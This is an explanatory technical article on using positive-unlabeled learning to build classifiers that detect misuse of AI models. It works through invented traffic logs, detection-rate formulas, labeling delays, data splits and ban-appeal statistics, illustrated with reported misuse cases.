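# Positive-unlabeled learning for AI misuse detection when some misuse goes unnoticed

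## Why detected misuse gives only positive labels

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a classifier to separate positive from negative examples when the only labeled training examples are confirmed positives. The rest of the data is an unlabeled mix of positives and negatives. Bekker and Davis (2020) give medical records as an example in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*. A record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but the patient may have others, because some people never see a doctor and conditions such as diabetes often go unnoticed.

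A company that offers an AI model to the public is in much the same position. Its staff can confirm that some conversations broke the rules, for instance by seeking help with malware or fraud. They know only that nobody has confirmed a violation in the rest. Misuse, the positive class, here means any conversation that breaks the chosen misuse policy, whether or not anyone noticed. All other use is benign.

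### From a flag to a label

Investigators label a conversation as misuse when they review the activity behind a lead and confirm a violation. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a web page about the team that investigates misuse of the company's Claude models, leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) adds reports from users. Automated detection relies on classifiers, which Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations during a conversation. Other tools summarize many interactions from one account and then examine the summaries together, or compare an account's activity with typical usage.

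Every step in that sequence looks for misuse, so none of them confirms that ordinary traffic is harmless. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, which is too many for any team of people to check. Reviewers sometimes clear a flagged conversation, such as one where a security researcher asks about malware. But the cleared conversations all come from the small share of traffic that was flagged, so they are a poor sample of benign use in general.

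An unlabeled conversation may therefore be a true negative or a positive that the labeling process missed, as Bekker and Davis say of PU data in general. Misuse can go unlabeled in several ways. The classifier's score may fall just below the alarm threshold. The harm may show only across many conversations that look innocent individually, which is the reason Anthropic gives for its account summaries. A banned user may also return under a new identity, whose conversations carry no label until someone links it to the banned user. One operator returned within days under new identities, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*.

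PU learning also assumes that its positive labels are correct, which is an idealization. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. About one appeal in nine succeeded, but most banned users never appealed, so the error rate across all bans could be higher or lower. A ban is also not the same as a misuse label. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported region, and a ban covers a whole account, which may hold many conversations that include both misuse and harmless use.

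### An invented traffic log

Developers do not know how much misuse they miss, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a developer's log holds 10,000,000 conversations, of which 10,000 are misuse, and the developer has found 4,000 of those through detection and review.

| | Labeled as misuse | Unlabeled | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misuse | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Benign use | 0 | 9,990,000 | 9,990,000 |
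| Total | 4,000 | 9,996,000 | 10,000,000 |

The developer can see the bottom row, but not the two figures above it in the "Unlabeled" column or the first two totals on the right.

The developer then trains a classifier and runs it over the unlabeled traffic. The classifier gives each conversation a score, which is higher the more the conversation resembles misuse, and flags every conversation that scores above a chosen threshold. At the threshold in this example, it flags 9,996 conversations, or 0.1% of the unlabeled traffic. Of these, 4,800 are hidden misuse and 5,196 are benign.

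The classifier flags 4,800 of the 6,000 misuse conversations, a true positive rate of 80%. It also flags 5,196 of the 9,990,000 benign conversations, a false positive rate of about 0.052%, or about one in two thousand. Of the 9,996 conversations it flags, 4,800 are misuse, a precision of 48%. More than half of the flags are false alarms despite the low false positive rate, because the unlabeled traffic contains 1,665 benign conversations for every hidden misuse conversation.

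Raising the threshold shrinks the list of flagged conversations. It usually improves precision and always risks missing more misuse.

### Notation

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) introduced a variable that records whether an example is labeled, separate from the variable that records its true class. Most later work builds on this distinction.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the log |
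|---|---|---|
| x | The features of a conversation: whatever the classifier can take into account, such as text or account history | |
| y | True class: 1 for misuse, 0 for benign use | y = 1 for 10,000 conversations |
| s | Label: 1 if detection and review have marked the conversation as misuse, otherwise 0 | s = 1 for 4,000 conversations |
| π | Overall misuse rate: the share of all traffic that is misuse | 0.1% |
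| c | Detection rate: the share of all misuse that carries a label | 0.4 |
| ρ | Hidden rate: the share of unlabeled traffic that is misuse | 0.06% |
| e(x) | Detection propensity: the probability that misuse with features x gets a label | depends on the assumption |

Only misuse gets a label, so P(s = 1 | x, y = 0) = 0. An example with s = 1 must therefore be misuse (y = 1), while an example with s = 0 may or may not be.

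Symbols vary between papers, so it helps to check them before using a formula. Bekker and Davis use α for the overall rate of positives and c for the label frequency. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses π for the share of negatives in the unlabeled pool, which would be 99.94% in the log.

The three rates π, c and ρ are tied together, and the link takes only a few steps to derive. A conversation is hidden misuse if it is misuse and detection missed it. The first has probability π, and among misuse the second has probability 1 − c, so hidden misuse makes up a share π(1 − c) of all traffic. Labeled conversations make up a share πc, since no benign conversation has a label, and this leaves 1 − πc for the unlabeled traffic. The hidden rate is the first share divided by the last:

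ρ = P(y = 1 | s = 0) = π(1 − c) / (1 − πc)

With π = 0.001 and a detection rate of c = 0.4, the numerator is 0.0006 and the denominator is 0.9996, so ρ = 0.00060024, or about 0.06%. When misuse is this rare, the denominator is so close to 1 that it barely changes the result. For a quick estimate, each labeled conversation implies (1 − c)/c hidden ones. At c = 0.4 that ratio is 1.5, so 4,000 labeled conversations imply 6,000 hidden ones.

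The formula applies when the unlabeled set is what remains of the log after removing the labeled misuse. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the same formula in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* and call this the one-sample setting. In their two-sample setting, the unlabeled set is a separate random draw from all traffic, including detected misuse, so its misuse share is π. For the log, the share is 0.06% in the one-sample setting and 0.1% in the two-sample setting. Wang and colleagues found that methods designed for two samples lose accuracy on one-sample data unless the mismatch is corrected.

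### Which misuse gets detected

The derivation used only the average detection rate, so it holds even if detection catches nearly all crude scams and almost no careful ones. Most PU methods, however, also require information about how the labeled misuse relates to the misuse that nobody found.

The simplest assumption is that detected and undetected misuse do not differ systematically. Elkan and Noto called this "selected completely at random", or SCAR. It means that every instance of misuse has the same chance of detection, whatever its features, so e(x) = c for all x. Under SCAR, the 4,000 labeled conversations are a random sample of all 10,000 misuse conversations, so what is true of them on average should also be true of the hidden 6,000. The developer can therefore use detected misuse to study misuse it has never seen. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* still describes SCAR as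 a standard assumption in the field.

Bekker and Davis define a weaker assumption, "selected at random" (SAR), in which the chance of detection may vary but depends only on the observed features x. In their medical example, whether a sick person visits a doctor depends on income and on how severe the symptoms are. SAR is similarly the more believable assumption for misuse detection, since detectors are designed to respond to some features more than others. But the developer must then know or estimate the chance of detection as a function e(x) instead of a single number.

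### Neighbouring methods

Ordinary supervised learning trains on confirmed examples of both classes. A developer can imitate this by labeling all unlabeled traffic benign. In the log, only 0.06% of those labels would be wrong, but 60% of all misuse would be labeled benign in the training data.

Random label noise means that some labels are wrong by accident. In the simplest version, every label has the same chance of being wrong. If each label in the log had a 0.06% chance of flipping, about 6 misuse conversations would lose their misuse label and about 5,994 benign ones would gain one. PU data have errors in only one direction. Under SCAR, a misuse conversation is counted as benign with probability 1 − c, here 0.6, but benign conversations are never labeled as misuse. Bekker and Davis therefore treat PU learning as a special case of label noise, called one-sided label noise, and some methods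 for noisy labels also work on PU data.

Anomaly detection looks for traffic that departs from the usual pattern. It can work without labels, but unusual traffic is not necessarily forbidden. A request for a fraudulent invoice may look like thousands of legitimate office tasks, while a conversation in a rare dialect about medieval metallurgy is unusual but harmless. A related approach, one-class classification, models only the known positives. Elkan and Noto objected that this discards the information in the unlabeled data, and that one-class methods depend heavily on tuning parameters that nobody had a good way to set.

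### Origins

Elkan and Noto credit a 1998 paper by F. Denis, on the theory of learning from positive examples, with first making the SCAR assumption explicit, before it had that name. According to Bekker and Davis, the term "PU learning" appeared in the early 2000s, when much of the work was on classifying text documents.

Elkan and Noto encountered this problem in molecular biology, where they wanted to find proteins missing from a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. Biologists had no list of negatives other than "all other proteins", which included the missing ones. Elkan and Noto's main result is that, under SCAR, P(s = 1 | x) = c · P(y = 1 | x). A classifier that predicts which examples are labeled therefore ranks examples in the same order as one that predicts which are positive, and dividing its output by c gives the probability that an example is positive.

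They tested two methods built on the lemma against an earlier one, the biased support vector machine, which treats unlabeled examples as negative but penalizes errors on the labeled positives more heavily. The positives were 2,453 database records. The unlabeled set had 4,906 records, and earlier manual work had identified 348 of them as positive, so they could check their results. The better of the two new methods reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate) of 0.942, against 0.928 for the biased support vector machine. A classifier that had every true label scored 0.947, so losing the negative labels lowered the score very little. But the conditions were favorable, since 7% of the unlabeled records were positive, more than a hundred times the rate of hidden misuse in the invented log, and about 88% of all positives had labels.

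Twelve years later, Bekker and Davis surveyed the scattered work and supplied much of the vocabulary for cases where SCAR fails. Security researchers have since adopted this framing. In *Applications of Positive Unlabeled (PU) and Negative Unlabeled (NU) Learning in Cybersecurity*, Dilworth and Gudla (2024) apply it to network intrusion detection, treating known malicious traffic as positive and all other traffic as unlabeled, though they call the approach underexplored in their field.

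### What the developer observes and what it must assume

The developer can count the logged conversations, the labels and the flags. It can also set aside some labeled misuse before training and see how much of it the classifier flags. If it sets aside 1,000 labeled conversations and the classifier flags 800, then under SCAR that 80% also estimates the true positive rate on hidden misuse.

The labels determine only the product πc, which is 4,000 in 10,000,000, or 0.04%. They do not determine π, c or ρ individually. A little misuse with good detection can give the same product as a lot of misuse with poor detection. Bekker and Davis conclude that PU data do not determine the overall rate of positives without a further assumption.

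The gap matters because precision depends on the hidden rate. Precision equals the true positive rate times ρ, divided by the share of unlabeled traffic that the classifier flags. In the log this is 0.8 × 0.0006 / 0.001, or 48%. Here is the same calculation with three different guesses at c, and with every observable count left as it was:

| Assumed detection rate c | Implied hidden misuse | Implied ρ | Hidden misuse among the 9,996 flags | Precision |
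|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 800 | 8% |
| 0.40 | 6,000 | 0.06% | 4,800 | 48% |
| 0.25 | 12,000 | 0.12% | 9,600 | 96% |

Given the same log, a developer who believes the first row would think the classifier nearly useless for enforcement, while one who believes the last row might act on its flags almost without review. The counts exclude some guesses. For example, a detection rate of 0.2 would imply 12,800 misuse conversations among 9,996 flags, which is impossible.

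All three rows also depend on SCAR, because they assume that the classifier flags 80% of hidden misuse. If hidden misuse is harder to recognize than detected misuse and the classifier flags only half of it, precision in the middle row drops from 48% to 30%, but every number that the developer can count stays the same.

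## Building the labeled and unlabeled sets

The invented log came with its 4,000 labels, but a developer who starts from raw traffic must first decide what counts as misuse, what unit to count it in, which features to record and when to stop collecting labels. Each decision changes π, c or ρ, so two teams at one company could calculate different hidden rates from the same traffic even if neither made a mistake.

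Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it includes real examples for most of these decisions. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and novel, so they show problems a data set can have but not how common those problems are.

### The policy

Labeling starts from a dated, written policy. Past bans are a risky substitute because the grounds for a ban can change. In August 2025, Anthropic named only breaches of its Usage Policy as grounds for a ban. By January 2026, it also named breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. The new wording may only describe what the company was already doing, but anyone who trains on bans from both periods should check what each ban was for.

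A ban under one policy may not be a valid positive label for another. In one biology case, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and then a program to optimize them, with the stated aim of finding new painkillers and other drugs. Anthropic designed its biological safety classifier to keep novices from building known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, so it largely didn't hinder this work. The company banned the account for using Claude from an unsupported region. The account is a clear positive under a regional policy, but if the developer copies the ban into the training data for a bioweapons classifier, the classifier may learn to treat venom pharmacology as misuse.

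It is safer to build a separate labeled set for each policy, with its own π, c and ρ. Suppose the log contains 10,000 misuse conversations, half fraud and half malware, and detection has found 3,500 of the fraud conversations and 500 of the malware ones. The detection rate is then 0.7 for fraud and 0.1 for malware, so the overall rate of 0.4 is too low for fraud and too high for malware.

### The unit

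A unit can be an exchange (one request and the model's reply), a conversation, an account or a campaign (everything investigators attribute to one operation). In the log, each unit is a conversation.

A small labeling unit, such as a single exchange, can leave out the evidence of misuse. GTG-15001 is Anthropic's name for a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, while Claude wrote the messages of invented people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and neither the deception nor the money-making was visible inside any exchange. In a few sampled exchanges, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, for instance when someone disclosed a serious illness, but this was not a reliable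 signal for a classifier.

Suppose 1,000 exchanges contain the same kind of roleplay, and 100 of them come from a scam. A classifier that sees only the text cannot distinguish those 100 from the other 900. If it flags all 1,000, its precision is 10%, and neither better training nor extra labels will raise it. The developer needs to label a unit large enough to show one operator playing thousands of supposedly real people.

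Large units have the opposite problem, because they include harmless activity. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russia-based freelancers who were writing software for a military drone swarm, but eight of the accounts held only ordinary freelance work. A developer who labels the whole campaign as misuse and applies that label to every conversation fills the positive set with ordinary programming. If the accounts behind the log's 4,000 labels also hold 6,000 harmless conversations, labeling every conversation in them as misuse gives 10,000 positives, 60% of which are wrong.

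Sometimes the correct label depends little on the text. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's replies and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. Every forwarded exchange could count as misuse under a policy against copying Claude's abilities without permission, even if the request was an engineer's everyday question.

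The rates also depend on whether the unit is a conversation or an account. Suppose the log's conversations come from 1,000,000 accounts, of which 500 contain misuse, and detection has found the 50 accounts with the most misuse, each with 80 misuse conversations.

| | Conversations | Accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Misuse | 10,000 | 500 |
| Labeled | 4,000 | 50 |
| Overall misuse rate π | 0.1% | 0.05% |
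| Detection rate c | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Hidden rate ρ | 0.06% | 0.045% |
| Hidden units per labeled unit | 1.5 | 9 |

A developer who took c = 0.4 from the conversations and applied it to accounts would expect 75 hidden offenders instead of 450.

The classifier's purpose usually determines which unit to train on. A classifier that interrupts a reply has to score exchanges, while one that sends accounts to investigators can score accounts. Whichever unit the developer chooses, each record should keep its conversation, account and campaign identifiers so the data can be regrouped later.

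### The features

The features x should contain only information that will exist when the classifier runs, and nothing that the labeling process produced. If an account record includes an investigator's case number, a classifier can predict almost perfectly which accounts have labels, because the case number and the label come from the same investigation. But it learns nothing about misuse among accounts that nobody has investigated. Earlier warnings, suspensions and drops in activity after a ban cause milder versions of the same problem.

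Features of a small unit can also draw on evidence from a larger one. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, He and Loh (2026) did this with fraud at Grab, the ride-hailing company where both work. They began with a warning sign that was too weak to act on, because in one promotion scam only 16% of the users who showed it were fraudsters. For each merchant or driver who received money, they then calculated what share of the paying users showed the sign and compared it with the normal share across the platform. This raised precision above 91% and caught more than 99% of the known fraudsters. However, the method relies on fraudsters sending their money to a small number of recipients, and many kinds of AI misuse have no equivalent to these recipients. He and Loh also tested it on only two past incidents.

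Similar features for detecting AI misuse might count how many accounts share a payment method or the same standing instructions. In the dating-app case, these features could have supplied some of the context missing from the text of an exchange.

### The time window and the freeze date

Every data set needs a time window, which decides what traffic goes in, and a freeze date, after which no new labels count. The two are separate because labels arrive late. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), card fraud comes to light days or weeks after the payment, when customers report charges they did not make. He and Loh describe delays of weeks to months for labels that depend on an investigation, and many cases are never investigated because investigators are few. In a credit card fraud case at Grab, police labels were so incomplete that the method's measured precision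 was only 17%. After checking flagged users without a label by hand, He and Loh estimated the true precision at 87% or more.

Delays in labeling misuse make recent traffic appear to contain less of it than it does. Suppose the log covers four weeks, with 2,500 misuse conversations in each week, and the developer freezes the labels at the end of the fourth week.

| Week | Labeled by the freeze date | Still hidden | Detection rate | Hidden rate |
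|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.040% |
| 2 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 0.50 | 0.050% |
| 3 | 875 | 1,625 | 0.35 | 0.065% |
| 4 | 375 | 2,125 | 0.15 | 0.085% |
| All | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0.40 | 0.060% |

The number of labels falls by three-quarters over the month, although the amount of misuse stays the same. A manager who watched only the labels might conclude that misuse was disappearing. A classifier could make a similar mistake if its features reveal the date, such as the name of a newly released model, because it would learn to associate recent traffic with having no label.

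The simplest remedy is to leave out the newest traffic. Without week 4, the log has 3,625 labels for 7,500 misuse conversations, so c rises to 0.48 and ρ falls to 0.052%. But the classifier then trains on nothing from the latest week, when a new form of misuse may have appeared. Another remedy is to wait until every conversation is at least, say, seven days old and count only the labels that arrived within seven days of each conversation. This lowers c but makes the weeks comparable.

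Some fields need a much longer wait. In *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025), researchers recorded the year of each violation and the year regulators announced it, which could be as much as 16 years later. They trusted a "no fraud" label only after it had stood for eight years, and they dropped newer clean cases from their test data. An AI developer can also wait before trusting that a conversation is benign, but waiting helps only if the developer keeps the conversation and someone re-examines it.

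According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an estimate from the available labels is merely out of date if the delay and the choice of which labels arrive are unrelated to the model's decision and the true class. If they depend on either one, the estimate is biased. The arrival of misuse labels depends on both, since benign conversations never get a label and flagged conversations are more likely to reach a reviewer.

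### When one finding relabels a block of traffic

Investigators can also label millions of exchanges at once. In the largest case in its account, Anthropic attributes a distillation campaign of over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Once investigators attribute such a campaign, every exchange in it that they had not already labeled changes from s = 0 to s = 1, though whether it was misuse stays the same.

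For example, suppose investigators discover that 3,000 of the 6,000 hidden misuse conversations in the log belong to one campaign.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labeled misuse | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Hidden misuse | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Detection rate c | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Hidden rate ρ | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| Hidden misuse among flags | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| Benign conversations among flags | 5,196 | 5,196 |
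| Precision on unlabeled traffic | 48% | 32% |

Both columns use the same classifier and threshold, and the classifier still flags 80% of hidden misuse. Its precision drops because investigators have moved half of the hidden misuse out of the unlabeled set. Someone comparing two classifiers using labels from different dates could mistake such a change for a difference in quality.

The published figures for the Alibaba case also depend on their dates. The Standard reported that Anthropic, in a letter to two US senators dated June 10, counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic's September figure is more than five times as high but covers a different, partly overlapping period. At close to 3 million exchanges a day, the eight weeks after June 5 could account for the whole increase, so one can't tell from the two totals how much older traffic Anthropic relabeled.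 Still, a data set frozen in June would differ greatly from one frozen in September.

A developer can store two dates with each label, one for the conversation and one for the decision to label it, so that it can reconstruct what it knew on any past day. For example, it could train a classifier on the labels it had in June and check whether the classifier flags conversations that investigators labeled only in September. Those conversations had gone unnoticed in June, so they are a harder test than the June labels, although they still leave out misuse that nobody has found yet.

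### Keeping each actor on one side of the split

Randomly splitting data into training and test sets works badly when many labels come from one campaign, because near-copies of the same conversation end up in both sets.

Setting aside a random fifth of the 7,000 labels above gives a test set with about 600 conversations from the large campaign and 800 from other actors. Suppose the classifier has learned the campaign's habits and flags 95% of its conversations, but only 60% of the others. It then flags 570 + 480 = 1,050 of the 1,400 test conversations, a true positive rate of 75%. If the next actor is as hard to recognize as the others, the classifier will flag only about 60% of that actor's conversations.

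Splitting by date alone does not prevent this. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. All three appear again in Anthropic's September account. A developer who trained on data up to March and tested on data from July would have had some of the same actors in both sets. Splitting by account is not enough either, because one campaign may use thousands of accounts. One account can also belong to more than one actor. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in the Alibaba case also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

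The developer therefore has to group accounts by actor, merge any groups that share an account, and assign each merged group to either training or testing. To test how well the classifier detects misuse by new actors, the test groups should also come from a later period than the training groups. Some leakage will remain because undetected misuse has not been attributed to an actor. The unlabeled training data may contain conversations from an actor in the test set whose accounts investigators have only partly identified.

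Campaigns also make the number of labels a poor guide to how much the developer knows. Suppose the log's 10,000 misuse conversations each had an independent 40% chance of detection. The number of labels would then fall between about 3,920 and 4,080 with 90% probability. If the conversations instead came from ten campaigns of 1,000, and each campaign was either detected in full or missed entirely, the 90% range would be 2,000 to 6,000. Every conversation would still have a 40% chance of a label, as SCAR requires, but the detection rate in any one log could easily be 20% or 60%.

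### Errors among the positives

The best public evidence on wrong labels comes from account bans. Anthropic's latest figures, for the first half of 2026, look quite different from those for the previous half-year.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Overturned bans | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
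| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The share of successful appeals roughly tripled. Wrongful bans may have become more common, reviewers may have become more lenient, or the mix of reasons for bans may have changed. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

Neither 10.6% nor 0.37% measures how often Anthropic bans an account wrongly. Bans are reviewed when users appeal, and someone who lost an account they relied on has more reason to appeal than someone who ran hundreds of disposable ones. That would make 10.6% too high as an estimate for all bans. The 0.37% rate is calculated as if all 11 million unappealed bans were correct. If 1% of those were wrong, they would add 110,000 wrongful bans, more than twice the number Anthropic overturned.

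The share of wrongly banned users who appeal is unknown. If reviewers always decide correctly, the number of wrongful bans is the 42,000 overturned bans divided by that share. If 30% of wrongly banned users appealed, there were about 140,000 wrongful bans, or 1.2% of all bans. If only 5% appealed, there were about 840,000, or 7.4%. Anthropic could estimate the number by reviewing a random sample of bans, whether or not the users had appealed.

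The developer should record the reason for each ban, since a ban is not the same as a misuse label. It should also keep reviewer-confirmed labels separate from those based only on an automated decision. When a reviewer overturns a misuse finding, the developer should remove the label.

Wrong labels do more damage when they share a theme than when they are random. If 200 of the log's 4,000 labels belong to random benign conversations, the classifier will flag almost none of those 200 in testing, so a true positive rate of 80% will look like 76%. Suppose instead that all 200 come from security professionals testing their own systems, and that the unlabeled traffic contains 20,000 similar conversations. A classifier that learns to flag the theme could add 20,000 false alarms to the 5,196 it already raises, and its precision would fall from 48% to 16%. The test would not reveal the problem, because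 it would count flags on the wrongly labeled conversations as correct.

### One sample or two

The developer must also choose between a one-sample and a two-sample design. In the one-sample design, the labeled positives come from a single log and the rest of that log is the unlabeled set. In the two-sample design, the positives come from one source, such as a file of past investigations, and the unlabeled set is drawn separately from all traffic. Bekker and Davis call these designs "single-training-set" and "case-control", respectively.

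Most PU formulas rest on one piece of subtraction. A developer who knows how the classifier treats misuse, and how much misuse the unlabeled set contains, can work out how it treats benign use:

share of benign use flagged = (share of unlabeled set flagged − m × true positive rate) / (1 − m)

The share of misuse in the unlabeled set, m, equals ρ in the one-sample design and π in the two-sample design. The log is a one-sample design, so m = 0.0006, and the formula gives (0.001 − 0.0006 × 0.8) / 0.9994, or 0.052%, as before. If the developer mistakenly used π = 0.001, the result would be 0.02%, and the developer would expect about 2,000 false alarms instead of 5,196 and a precision of 80% instead of 48%. When misuse is rare, ρ is close to (1 − c) times π, so the error from using π instead of ρ grows with the detection rate.

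In a two-sample design, some formulas pool the two sets and define c as the labeled share of all positives in the pool. This c doesn't measure how well detection works, because the developer can change it by choosing a larger or smaller sample. Suppose a developer combines 4,000 labeled conversations with a random draw of 1,000,000, which contains 1,000 misuse conversations. The pool has 5,000 positives, so c is 0.8. With a draw of 10,000,000 and the same share of misuse, c would be about 0.29. The share of misuse in the draw, π, doesn't depend on the size of the draw.

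To make two-sample methods work on one-sample data, Wang and colleagues propose adding the labeled positives back to the unlabeled set whenever the method calculates something over that set. In the log, adding the 4,000 labeled conversations to the 9,996,000 unlabeled ones restores the original 10,000,000 and the misuse share of π.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the repair raised the accuracy of one early method, uPU, from 80.2% to 85.9% with one division of the image classes into positive and negative, and from 66.2% to 77.2% with a second. A newer method, Dist-PU, slipped from 73.5% to 72.6% on the second division, a difference well within the variation between runs. Half of the test images were positive, so the results give little indication of how large the gain would be for traffic in which one conversation in a thousand is misuse.

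The misuse rate in the classifier's input depends on where the developer runs it. If it runs after existing detection, on traffic from which investigators have already removed the misuse they found, the rate is the hidden rate ρ and the classifier's precision is 48%. If it runs on all incoming traffic, the rate is higher because the traffic also includes misuse that existing detection would have caught. In a million such conversations, the classifier would flag 800 of the 1,000 that are misuse and about 520 benign ones, for a precision of 61%.

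## What happens when unlabeled traffic is treated as benign

The simplest way to train on this data is to ignore the hidden misuse. The developer trains an ordinary classifier, treating the log's 4,000 labeled conversations as misuse and the other 9,996,000 as benign. Bekker and Davis note that people often do this, even though the assumption is plainly false, because it lets them use standard methods. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) calls the result the naive classifier. It learns to predict the label s, while the developer wants to know the true class y.

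### Why the ranking survives

A conversation has a label only if it is misuse and detection found it. For conversations with features x, this means

P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) · P(s = 1 | x, y = 1)

The last factor is the detection propensity e(x), which equals c under SCAR. This gives Elkan and Noto's result:

P(s = 1 | x) = c · P(y = 1 | x)

Suppose 1,000 conversations share the same features and 900 of them are misuse. If detection labels 40% of misuse (c = 0.4), it labels about 360 of them. A classifier that perfectly estimates the chance of a label gives all 1,000 a score of 0.36, although each is 90% likely to be misuse.

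| Probability of misuse | Ideal naive score at c = 0.4 | Flagged at a cut of 0.5 | Flagged at a cut of 0.2 |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | No | Yes |
| 90% | 0.36 | No | Yes |
| 50% | 0.20 | No | Yes, just |
| 30% | 0.12 | No | No |
| 1% | 0.004 | No | No |

No conversation can score above 0.4, so the usual threshold of 0.5 flags nothing, however blatant the misuse. The threshold that matches a 50% chance of misuse is half of c, or 0.2. The developer has to know c to set it correctly. A developer who believed c was 0.8 would set the threshold at 0.4 and still miss conversations that are 90% likely to be misuse.

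The ranking doesn't depend on c, because every score shrinks by the same factor. If reviewers read the 10,000 highest-scoring conversations each week, an ideal naive classifier sends them the same conversations as an ideal classifier trained on the true classes.

On Elkan and Noto's protein data, a classifier trained on labeled against unlabeled records ranked positives above negatives almost as well as one trained on the true classes. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, was 0.9895, compared with 0.9912 for the classifier trained on the true classes. But most positives in that data had labels, so few were wrongly treated as negatives in training.

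### A different cut for traffic already searched

The cut of 0.2 applies to all traffic, including misuse that existing detection would catch. If the developer instead searches the unlabeled part of an old log, the same score means a lower chance of misuse. Of the 1,000 conversations above, 640 have no label and 540 of those are misuse, which is 84% instead of 90%. Elkan and Noto give the general formula, where g is the naive score:

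P(y = 1 | x, s = 0) = (1 − c)/c · g/(1 − g)

With c = 0.4, the probability that an unlabeled item is misuse reaches 50% at g = 0.25. The gap between this cutoff and the one for all traffic widens as detection improves. At c = 0.8, the cutoff is about 0.67 for unlabeled traffic and 0.4 for all traffic.

### How a trained model departs from the ideal

These results describe true probabilities, which a trained model only approximates because it learns from a limited sample and may be unable to represent the right function. Logistic regression, for example, fits an S-shaped curve that rises towards 1, but the probability of a label levels off at 0.4 in the log. Logistic regression therefore can't describe the probability of a label exactly, even if it could do so for the probability of misuse.

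The damage from treating unlabeled traffic as benign can be small once the classifier's scores are corrected. Elkan and Noto simulated 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, labeled a fifth of the positives and fitted logistic regression. After they corrected for c, the probability that a positive is labeled, the boundary looked different from the one fitted to the true classes, but the two agreed closely wherever both classes had many points. They also warn that naive Bayes, decision trees and support vector machines often produce poor probabilities, so a developer should recalibrate those scores before dividing them by c.

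Large neural networks have a worse problem because they can memorize their training data. A network that uses only what the 1,000 conversations have in common can do no better than score them all at 0.36. If it can also tell them apart by a username or an unusual typo, it can score the 360 labeled conversations at 1 and the other 640 at 0. This fits the training labels perfectly but puts 540 hidden misuse conversations at the bottom of the ranking. *Positive-unlabeled convolutional neural networks for particle picking in cryo-electron micrographs* (2018) points out that the training objective favors this outcome, because the loss is lowest when the model completely separates labeled from unlabeled examples.

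*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) reports this for ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, trained on a two-class version of the CIFAR photographs. As training went on, the network gave very low scores to all unlabeled images, both positive and negative.

However, memorization takes time because networks tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, and most unlabeled examples really are negative. In experiments in *Revisiting Sample Selection Approach to Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2019), hidden positives made up most of the examples that the network fitted worst after about 50 passes through the data. By 200 passes, more of the worst-fitted examples were negatives, so the hidden positives were harder to pick out. *Beyond Myopia* (2023) proves that, in a simple linear model, early training improves accuracy on the wrongly labeled examples, but the model memorizes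 every wrong label if training continues without limit.

A developer can reduce the damage by stopping training early and by never scoring a conversation with a model that trained on it. For example, the developer can divide the log into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, then repeat until every part has scores. As with any test split, all of an actor's conversations should stay in the same part.

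### What rebalancing does to the scores

The log has 2,499 unlabeled conversations for every labeled one. Developers often even out such lopsided data before training, for example by keeping all 4,000 labeled conversations and a random 4,000 of the unlabeled ones. This multiplies the odds of a label by 2,499 for every x. The ranking stays the same in theory, but the scores change completely:

| Probability of misuse | Ideal score on the full log | Ideal score after balancing |
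|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.9993 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.9984 |
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.50 |

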